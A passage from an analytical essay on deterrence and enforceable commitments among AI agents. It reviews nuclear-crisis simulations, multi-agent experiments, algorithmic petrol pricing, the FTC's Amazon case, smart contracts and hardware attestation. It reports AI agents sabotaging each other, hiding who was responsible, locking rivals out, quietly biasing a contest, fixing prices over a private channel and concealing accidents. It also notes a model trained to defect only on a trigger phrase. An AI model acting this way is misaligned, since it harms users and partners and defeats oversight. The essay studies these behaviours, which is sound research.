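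Threats seldom made opponents back down. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and demonstrations as well as strikes, opponents de-escalated 25% of the time. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) summary for general readers, gives 25% as the rate after battlefield nuclear use, but the paper puts that rate at 18%, and a separate count in its appendix finds de-escalation in only 4 of 28 cases. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" did little better, with opponents de-escalating after 27% of the 285 made. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.

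These figures measure deterrence poorly. A deterrent succeeds when the other side does nothing, but Payne counted opponents that stepped down, which is closer to what Schelling called compellence. An opponent that had meant to strike but held its position instead would count as a failure. The 25% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents step down after mild moves.

The rules also discouraged retreat. A player that de-escalated while the other side pressed on lost territory, and in several scenarios players were warned that a country that backed down would lose its allies or attract new challengers. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so unlike in a social dilemma, the players had no shared benefit to protect. Under those incentives, yielding to a threat makes sense only if the player fears it a great deal.

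### Trusted to hold back

Payne concludes that models gained credibility more from what they did than from what they announced or how many weapons they had. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats, seven times as many as Claude, but often acted more mildly than it had threatened, and opponents came to regard it as a bluffer. Claude built trust in minor matters, where its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once a crisis grew serious, Claude usually went further than it had announced.

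The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Claude's threats led to de-escalation 29% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27%, so the difference in reputation showed up in what opponents wrote about each other but hardly in whether they retreated. Under the scoring rules, a threat to destroy cities also gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until someone had used a nuclear weapon.

Payne's finding about restraint is clearer. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly said it would hold back and then did so. Opponents believed it, escalated past the point where it would follow, and beat it in all four games it played against other models. In the deterrence condition, its arsenal made *F* large, but opponents had learned that *q* was close to zero.

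GPT-5.2 then won six of its eight deadline games against other models. In one, it held back for most of the game and launched several nuclear strikes on turn 19, just before the deadline. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. That record became a poor guide as soon as the incentives changed, much as a record of cooperation is a poor guide to how a player will act in a known last round. The deadline scenarios also had different storylines, some about national survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

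The simulation also included accidents that escalated a player's action beyond the level it had chosen. These occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the affected player knew that the escalation was unintended. No model told its opponent about an accident, although the models were prompted to consider it, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Opponents could not have verified an admission, so agents in this position would need a shared record that distinguishes accidents from deliberate actions.

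### Agents that locked each other out

Payne told the models that they faced a dangerous rival. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents came to believe this without being told. Three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, but each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

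Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own, and some disguised who was responsible. How these conflicts ended depended on the model:

- With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, meaning that all three agents agreed to a resolution.
- With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended when one agent shut the others out, or never settled at all.
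- Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, by one means or another.

In many of the truces, the agents realized that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologized, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. But in some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked the others out and then restored their access. A high rate of truces therefore doesn't mean that the agents held back. Anthropic finds that greater capability does not reliably make models more cooperative and lets them take forceful action sooner. A lockout has the same appeal as moving first in a commitment race, since it decides the outcome before anyone can respond.

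In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up their claims. Anthropic calls this a "self-negotiated commitment device". The agents created it without an outside enforcer, which is encouraging, although the agent writing in Rust privately looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor its own version. The losers also abandoned what their users had asked for. Those users might reasonably prefer that to endless sabotage, but they would probably want to be consulted.

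All three agents in each episode were copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier than it would be between different developers' agents. Similarity can also make cooperation harder. Anthropic found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. When agents had to share a computer's job queue and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

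The agents cooperated readily when others bore the cost. Anthropic put three to eight profit-maximizing agents in a market with a private channel, and they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

### Sanctions that left the offender unmoved

Neither of these simulations had an authority that punished wrongdoing. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) added one to CoordX World, a simulated town of ten agents that all ran on one Grok model. The agents could talk, work, vote, punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The town was a reconstruction of Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which all ten Grok agents had died within four days.

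The researchers compared four arrangements, with five runs of three simulated days each. In two of them, a victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. One of these two based the chance of proof on Australian crime statistics, while the other made proof certain by keeping a signed record of every action. In the last arrangement, software blocked criminal acts before they took effect.

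| | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **No enforcement** | 191 | 39 |
| **Sanctions, uncertain proof** | 267 | 18 |
| **Sanctions, certain proof** | 260 | 9 |
| **Crimes blocked** | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, had a profile instructing it to "manufacture productive conflict" through physical confrontations. It committed most of the crimes and, judging by the totals, sanctions did not reduce its offending. The other nine agents committed fewer than half as many crimes when sanctions existed. This drop is consistent with deterrence, but results varied too much between runs for five with sanctions and five without to be conclusive. Few crimes led to a sanction because agents had to walk to the police station to file a report, so the nine were probably responding to what their prompts said about enforcement. Wang and colleagues' simulated citizens likewise committed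 fewer crimes when the prompt described a harsher penalty.

In a further study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. The signed record proved 92% of those reports, compared with 42% when proof was uncertain. Even so, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this result mostly describes one agent with an unusual profile. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, much as people retaliate against those who punish them.

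Under the deterrence condition, these sanctions should fail. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Sanctions therefore deter only if more than 38% of crimes (80/210) lead to a proven report. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 if it was not, so an agent that cared only about influence would have kept offending. With certain proof, a penalty of 250 points would have been just enough to deter it.

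A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor either. In some earlier runs, the researchers removed the effects of influence, and crime fell in three of the six matched pairs and rose in the other three. If agents were not committing crimes to gain influence, the threat of losing it would hardly deter them. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile called for.

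### Blocking the act beforehand

Blocking prevented every crime because the software refused to carry out criminal acts. It refused 124 attempts across eight runs in two studies, 109 of them by Anchor, which never stopped trying. Another version permitted a limited number of each kind of crime. When agents in one run had used up their allowance for intimidation, they moved on to punching. A list of forbidden acts therefore has to be complete. It also can't prevent harm done through permitted acts, such as a misleading message. The researchers did not measure what honest agents lose when software restricts them.

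Sanctions also depend on who runs the software. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organizations and let one of them host the system. No crimes occurred under an honest host, but when the host was programmed to cheat, 71 crimes by its own agents succeeded and all 55 of its false accusations led to sanctions against innocent agents. The victims did not retaliate or stop reporting. The same cheating failed when every organization checked each action against a shared record.

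Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind that shared record, and all three designed the rule system that runs on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which limits selective reporting. But an honest central host did as well as their protocol, which had an advantage only against scripted cheats that its rules already excluded. No agent could attack the protocol itself, so the comparison illustrates what the design is for but does not test its security.

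They cite similar results from a simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), where 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and bartered for the other two. An agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. After round 50 of 200, the researchers added programmed cheats in stages until there were 16. The table shows what honest agents earned on average over the whole run under five of the eight arrangements.

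| | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| **Mediator that guarantees both deliveries** | 1,556 |
| **Messages only** | 1,209 |
| **Contracts with a penalty for breach** | 1,130 |
| **Court that hears complaints for a fee** | 852 |
| **Costly sanctions by other agents** | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. The mediator they used for prevention was free, took one step to use, and ensured that no trade between agents using it could fail. But the test was biased against punishment, because the cheats were programmed to always defect, so no penalty could have deterred them.

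Ng and Shen attribute the sanctions' poor result to second-order free-riding. That cannot be the full explanation, since a market in which nobody punished should have done about as well as one with messages only. The market with sanctions earned far less even in the first 50 rounds (189 compared with 318), before any cheats had arrived. Agents may have wasted payoff on pointless sanctions, or the gap may partly reflect chance, as each arrangement ran only once. Single runs seem to vary a good deal. When the researchers later had language models try to wreck the mediated market, the most damaging attack lowered honest agents' payoff by 13%, but the crudest raised it by 14%.

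Contracts did worse than messages alone, unlike in CoopEval, where one contract covered a whole game. Here, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each trade, and trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents also breached 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice what a consumer gained from one unit. Agents programmed to cheat presumably committed some of those breaches.

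### Why a penalty may not register

The deterrence condition compares a penalty with the gain from defecting, which assumes that the agent cares about both. Suppose that it gives the penalty a weight *w*, where 1 means that a lost point matters as much as a gained one. In the shared dilemma, the condition then becomes

*wdqF* > 1.

If *w* is zero, neither certain detection nor a harsher penalty deters the agent. If *w* is negative, as it may have been for Anchor, a harsher penalty makes the offence more attractive.

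In many experiments on language models, the prompt effectively sets *w* to 1. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that researchers often tell agents to maximize their payoff, or describe a game that the model will recognize. Penalties can work in such settings. In one run of a public goods simulation in *Bias Cascade* (2026), contributions fell from 46% to zero without punishment but rose from 49% to 56% with it, and stayed there although nobody punished again after the start. Final contributions were higher with punishment in every repetition. However, Teo's largest model did not respond to a penalty that should have been large enough, so even a clear payoff doesn't guarantee that an agent will take a penalty into account.

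For a penalty to deter an agent, the agent also has to know about it when it makes its next choice. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the results in CoordX World, where agents could read about their sanctions. Forgetting could matter for an agent that starts each task with an empty memory, since past punishment wouldn't affect its choices unless somebody put the record into its prompt. An operator can also replace a punished agent with a copy that has no bad record.

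An agent's instructions can outweigh a penalty it understands. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating on the shared machine for the sake of their assigned task, and Anchor did what its profile described. Instructions can even make punishment work against its purpose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents were prompted to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all of them cheated, and they punished those who had punished cheating.

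An agent's owner, who writes its instructions, may be easier to deter than the agent. A fine or a forfeited deposit gives the owner a reason to rewrite the prompt or withdraw the agent, even if the agent is indifferent to the penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that courts, contracts and liability still apply to the organizations that run agents. This works only if someone can trace the agent to its owner and the owner steps in before the agent, which may act every few seconds, does much more harm.

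## Automated deterrence and enforced promises in deployed systems

Companies already let software set their prices, and this software can respond quickly when a competitor cuts its own. A quick response alone can make such cuts unprofitable. Suppose two shops each sell 100 units a day at a profit of $10 a unit. One cuts its price by $2 for 30 days and takes all the other's customers until the other matches the cut. It earns $1,600 a day before the match and $800 a day afterwards, compared with $1,000 if it had left its price alone. The cut therefore increases its profit only if the other shop takes more than 7.5 days to match it. The threat to match is also credible, because the other shop earns $800 a day by matching and nothing by holding its price.

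### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which shares the prices with apps and websites. Germany introduced the rule partly out of concern about tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an explicit agreement. But the rule also lets every station see its competitors' prices, so *d*, the chance of detecting a price cut, is close to 1.

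Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in four measures of how each station set its prices: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to competitors, and the responses to changes in crude oil prices and in local weather. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe these measures in an article of the same name. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two of the measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

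Stations that adopt software may differ in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can support new technology but is unlikely to base that decision on conditions at a single station.

Estimated this way, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postal area saw no such increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The increase was almost 40% compared with areas where none did. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, a station should have gained from it even when its competitors did not adopt it.

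An earlier version of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on areas with exactly two stations. When only one station adopted the software, margins did not change significantly. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%. However, both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such areas, and the standard error implies a range of about 1 to 5.5 cents for the increase. The increase grew over time, from 0.6 cents in the first six months after both had adopted to 1.2 cents in the next six and 3.9 cents after a year. This fits software that gradually learned to keep prices high, since software that had merely failed to learn how to compete would probably have produced high margins from the start.

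Once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to a price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to an increase with an increase. This could be retaliation, but the shop in the opening example would do the same if it only wanted to keep its customers. In simulated markets, researchers could force one algorithm to cut its price and observe the consequences, whereas two real petrol stations might cut their prices at about the same time because local demand fell.

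Assad and colleagues also couldn't see the software's rules or tell whether managers overrode them. Two stations might have used the same supplier, whose software could have coordinated their prices by combining their data. The study is therefore good evidence that the software weakened competition, but not that fear of retaliation was the reason.

### The case against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had access to a company's internal documents, which the petrol study lacked. In September 2023, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon. According to HackerNoon's copy of the complaint, Amazon designed an algorithm "to deter other online stores from offering lower prices" than its own. The Spokesman-Review reports the allegation that Jeff Wilke, a former senior executive, deployed the algorithm to avoid a "perfectly competitive market".

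The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) gives the example of Zulily, an online shop with about a hundredth of Amazon's US sales. In late 2019, Zulily began displaying its lower prices next to Amazon's and Walmart's. Amazon's algorithm allegedly copied Zulily's price cuts so quickly that prices spiralled downwards and Zulily withdrew the products. Zulily ended the campaign after a few months.

Amazon allegedly also punished suppliers whose products were cheaper on Zulily by removing their offers from the Buy Box, the part of a product page where shoppers usually buy. One supplier lost the Buy Box on nearly 2,000 products, and several stopped selling to Zulily. Since Amazon used both methods together, Zulily's retreat doesn't show what the price-matching algorithm would have achieved alone.

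Amazon replied that it tries to match other retailers' low prices and that the FTC "has it backwards". It argued that an FTC win would force it to stop much of what it does to offer low prices.

The same price-matching algorithm could both help and harm shoppers. They benefit when Amazon matches a discount, but they lose if competitors expect the match and never offer the discount. If Amazon would match anyway to keep its customers, its policy is a warning in Schelling's terms rather than a threat, but it could deter discounts just as well. Measuring the harm requires estimating how many discounts competitors would have offered without the policy. Internal documents can show what Amazon intended, but they are weaker evidence of that number.

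The complaint also describes a second algorithm, Project Nessie, which raised prices on products where Amazon predicted that other stores would follow. In passages that GeekWire published, the FTC claims that Nessie generated more than $1 billion in excess profit. An Amazon spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, that it was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon had stopped using it several years earlier.

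The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that both sides responded to each other's last major pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, with replies due on December 23. Judge John Chun is scheduled to hear the case in Seattle, without a jury, from March 29, 2027. That date may change, since Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether delays in a California case against Amazon should postpone the trial.

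### Deposits held by code

A seller that matches price cuts doesn't need anyone to trust it, but an agent that wants a stranger's cooperation in a single deal needs to make a promise the stranger can check. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and hardware as possible sources of commitment, and notes that each depends on some social infrastructure. Letting agents pay each other isn't enough, because an instant payment commits the buyer but leaves the seller free to deliver nothing.

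The seller could put a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The program can hold the money and release it only under conditions written in its code. The buyer can check the code, the size of the deposit and whether anyone can still change the rules. The buyer doesn't need to know which model the seller runs, because the seller can't break its promise and keep the deposit by switching models.

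The code can respond only to what the ledger records. If two agents swap digital assets on the same ledger, the contract can make both transfers happen together or not at all. But if one agent promises a careful legal analysis, somebody must report whether it delivered one. Suppose the reporter catches 60% of breaches (*p* = 0.6) and wrongly reports a breach in 10% of honest deals (*e* = 0.1). The condition (*p* − *e*)*F* > 1 then requires a deposit *F* above 2. A dishonest agent could also bribe the reporter to avoid losing its deposit, which would be worthwhile whenever the bribe is smaller than the deposit.

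A deposit also gives no protection against actions the contract doesn't cover. For example, an agent that has promised not to sell a client's data could pass it to another agent that has the same owner but made no such promise.

Smart contracts are also open to attack. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) asks whether the commitments assumed in research would survive real incentives. Its abstract notes that blockchain-based devices already coordinate algorithmic agents, sometimes with millions or billions of dollars at stake. To illustrate the security problems, it uses maximal extractable value, the profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions on a blockchain. For example, an operator who sees that an agent is about to buy something can buy it first and resell it to the agent at a higher price.

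Control over the order could be especially valuable when agents race to commit. In the Chicken game discussed earlier, the first player to commit gets 5 and the other gets 1, so each would pay up to 4 to have its commitment recorded first. Agents could encrypt their commitments until the ledger has fixed the order, but they would still have to reveal them before anyone acted.

### Proof of which program is running

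The theory of program equilibrium assumes that the code a player shows is the code that will run. Hardware can help verify this. Some processors run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The other party can then compare the fingerprint with that of a program it trusts.

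A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular program produced an output, without revealing the program's private data. For a large neural network, however, producing the proof takes far more computation than running the network.

An owner could prove that it is running one model and then let another model act, so the proof must accompany every action. For example, the protected program could be the only one with the key needed to authorize payments. The proof must also cover the agent's instructions and memory, because the same model may cooperate under one prompt and defect under another. Even then, an owner with physical access to the machine may be able to extract its keys.

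### Why reading weights is different from reading code

Knowing which neural network an agent runs doesn't tell the other party what the agent will do. In the short programs studied in theory, the decision rule is written in the code, so another program can search for a proof that the first will cooperate. A large language model's behavior depends on how billions of numbers, called weights, combine to process a particular input, and no single weight expresses a rule such as "cooperate if the other player does". No known method can prove from the weights that such a model will keep a promise in every situation it might face.

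The other party could test the model instead, but tests easily miss rare failures. A model that defects in one situation in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 random tests. Its owner could also train it to defect only when its input contains a certain phrase, which random tests would almost never include.

If two agents had access to each other's weights, each could predict the other's choice by running the other's network on the input it would face, as the simulation-based programs do. Firms that don't want to share their weights could load both networks into protected hardware. But the prediction is reliable only if the real input, and any random numbers used to generate the answer, exactly match those in the simulation.

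Putting a short program between the network and the outside world would be more practical. The network could negotiate freely, while the program blocked any payment that would break the agreement. The other party would need to understand only the short program, and the owner could replace the network without weakening the promise. However, like the software that blocked crimes in CoordX World, the program can stop only actions that pass through it.

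### Platforms that enforce deals

A platform that both agents trade through can hold the buyer's money until the seller delivers, keep records and exclude cheats. The agents can check its published rules and past conduct, but they usually have to trust its account of what happened in their own deal. In CoordX World, every false accusation by a dishonest host led to innocent agents being punished.

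Exclusion deters an agent only if it values its place on the platform and can't return under a new name. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes reputation as an asset that agents can put up as collateral, and suggests that AI research could help verify agents' identities.

A platform can also enforce its rules reliably but choose rules that serve itself. If the FTC's account is right, Amazon could detect sellers' lower prices on other sites and impose a costly penalty by removing the Buy Box. These powers make deterrence effective, but Amazon allegedly used them to discourage discounts. Before joining a platform, an agent's owner should consider what the platform's penalties deter as well as how reliably it imposes them.

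### Holding the owner liable

An agent's promise can also bind the firm or person that owns it. The other party can verify who the owner is, what the contract says and perhaps whether the owner has enough money to pay damages. The owner still owes the debt after replacing the model. A court can decide questions that are hard to express in code, such as whether an analysis was careless.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive. Suppose a lawsuit costs $5,000, which the victim can't recover, and succeeds 80% of the time. A victim who cares only about money will sue only over losses above $6,250. An agent that cheats thousands of partners out of $100 each would face no lawsuits unless the victims could combine their claims. An owner can also operate the agent through a company with no assets, leaving victims nothing to collect. Deposits are better suited to small deals and unknown owners, while liability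 is more useful when the stakes are large and someone has to judge the outcome.

The law may also not prohibit the harm. Clark and Ershov point out that competition authorities have focused on explicit communication between firms. In most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would therefore break no competition law, even if the software learned to collude. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, considered reforms in case evidence of such collusion emerged. Accused firms might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and regulators might also hold software suppliers responsible.

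Clark and Ershov also suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that respond to price cuts with a trigger strategy. Such a test would need to look beyond the first response, because an algorithm's initial price cut may be either a punishment for a competitor or just a way to keep customers.
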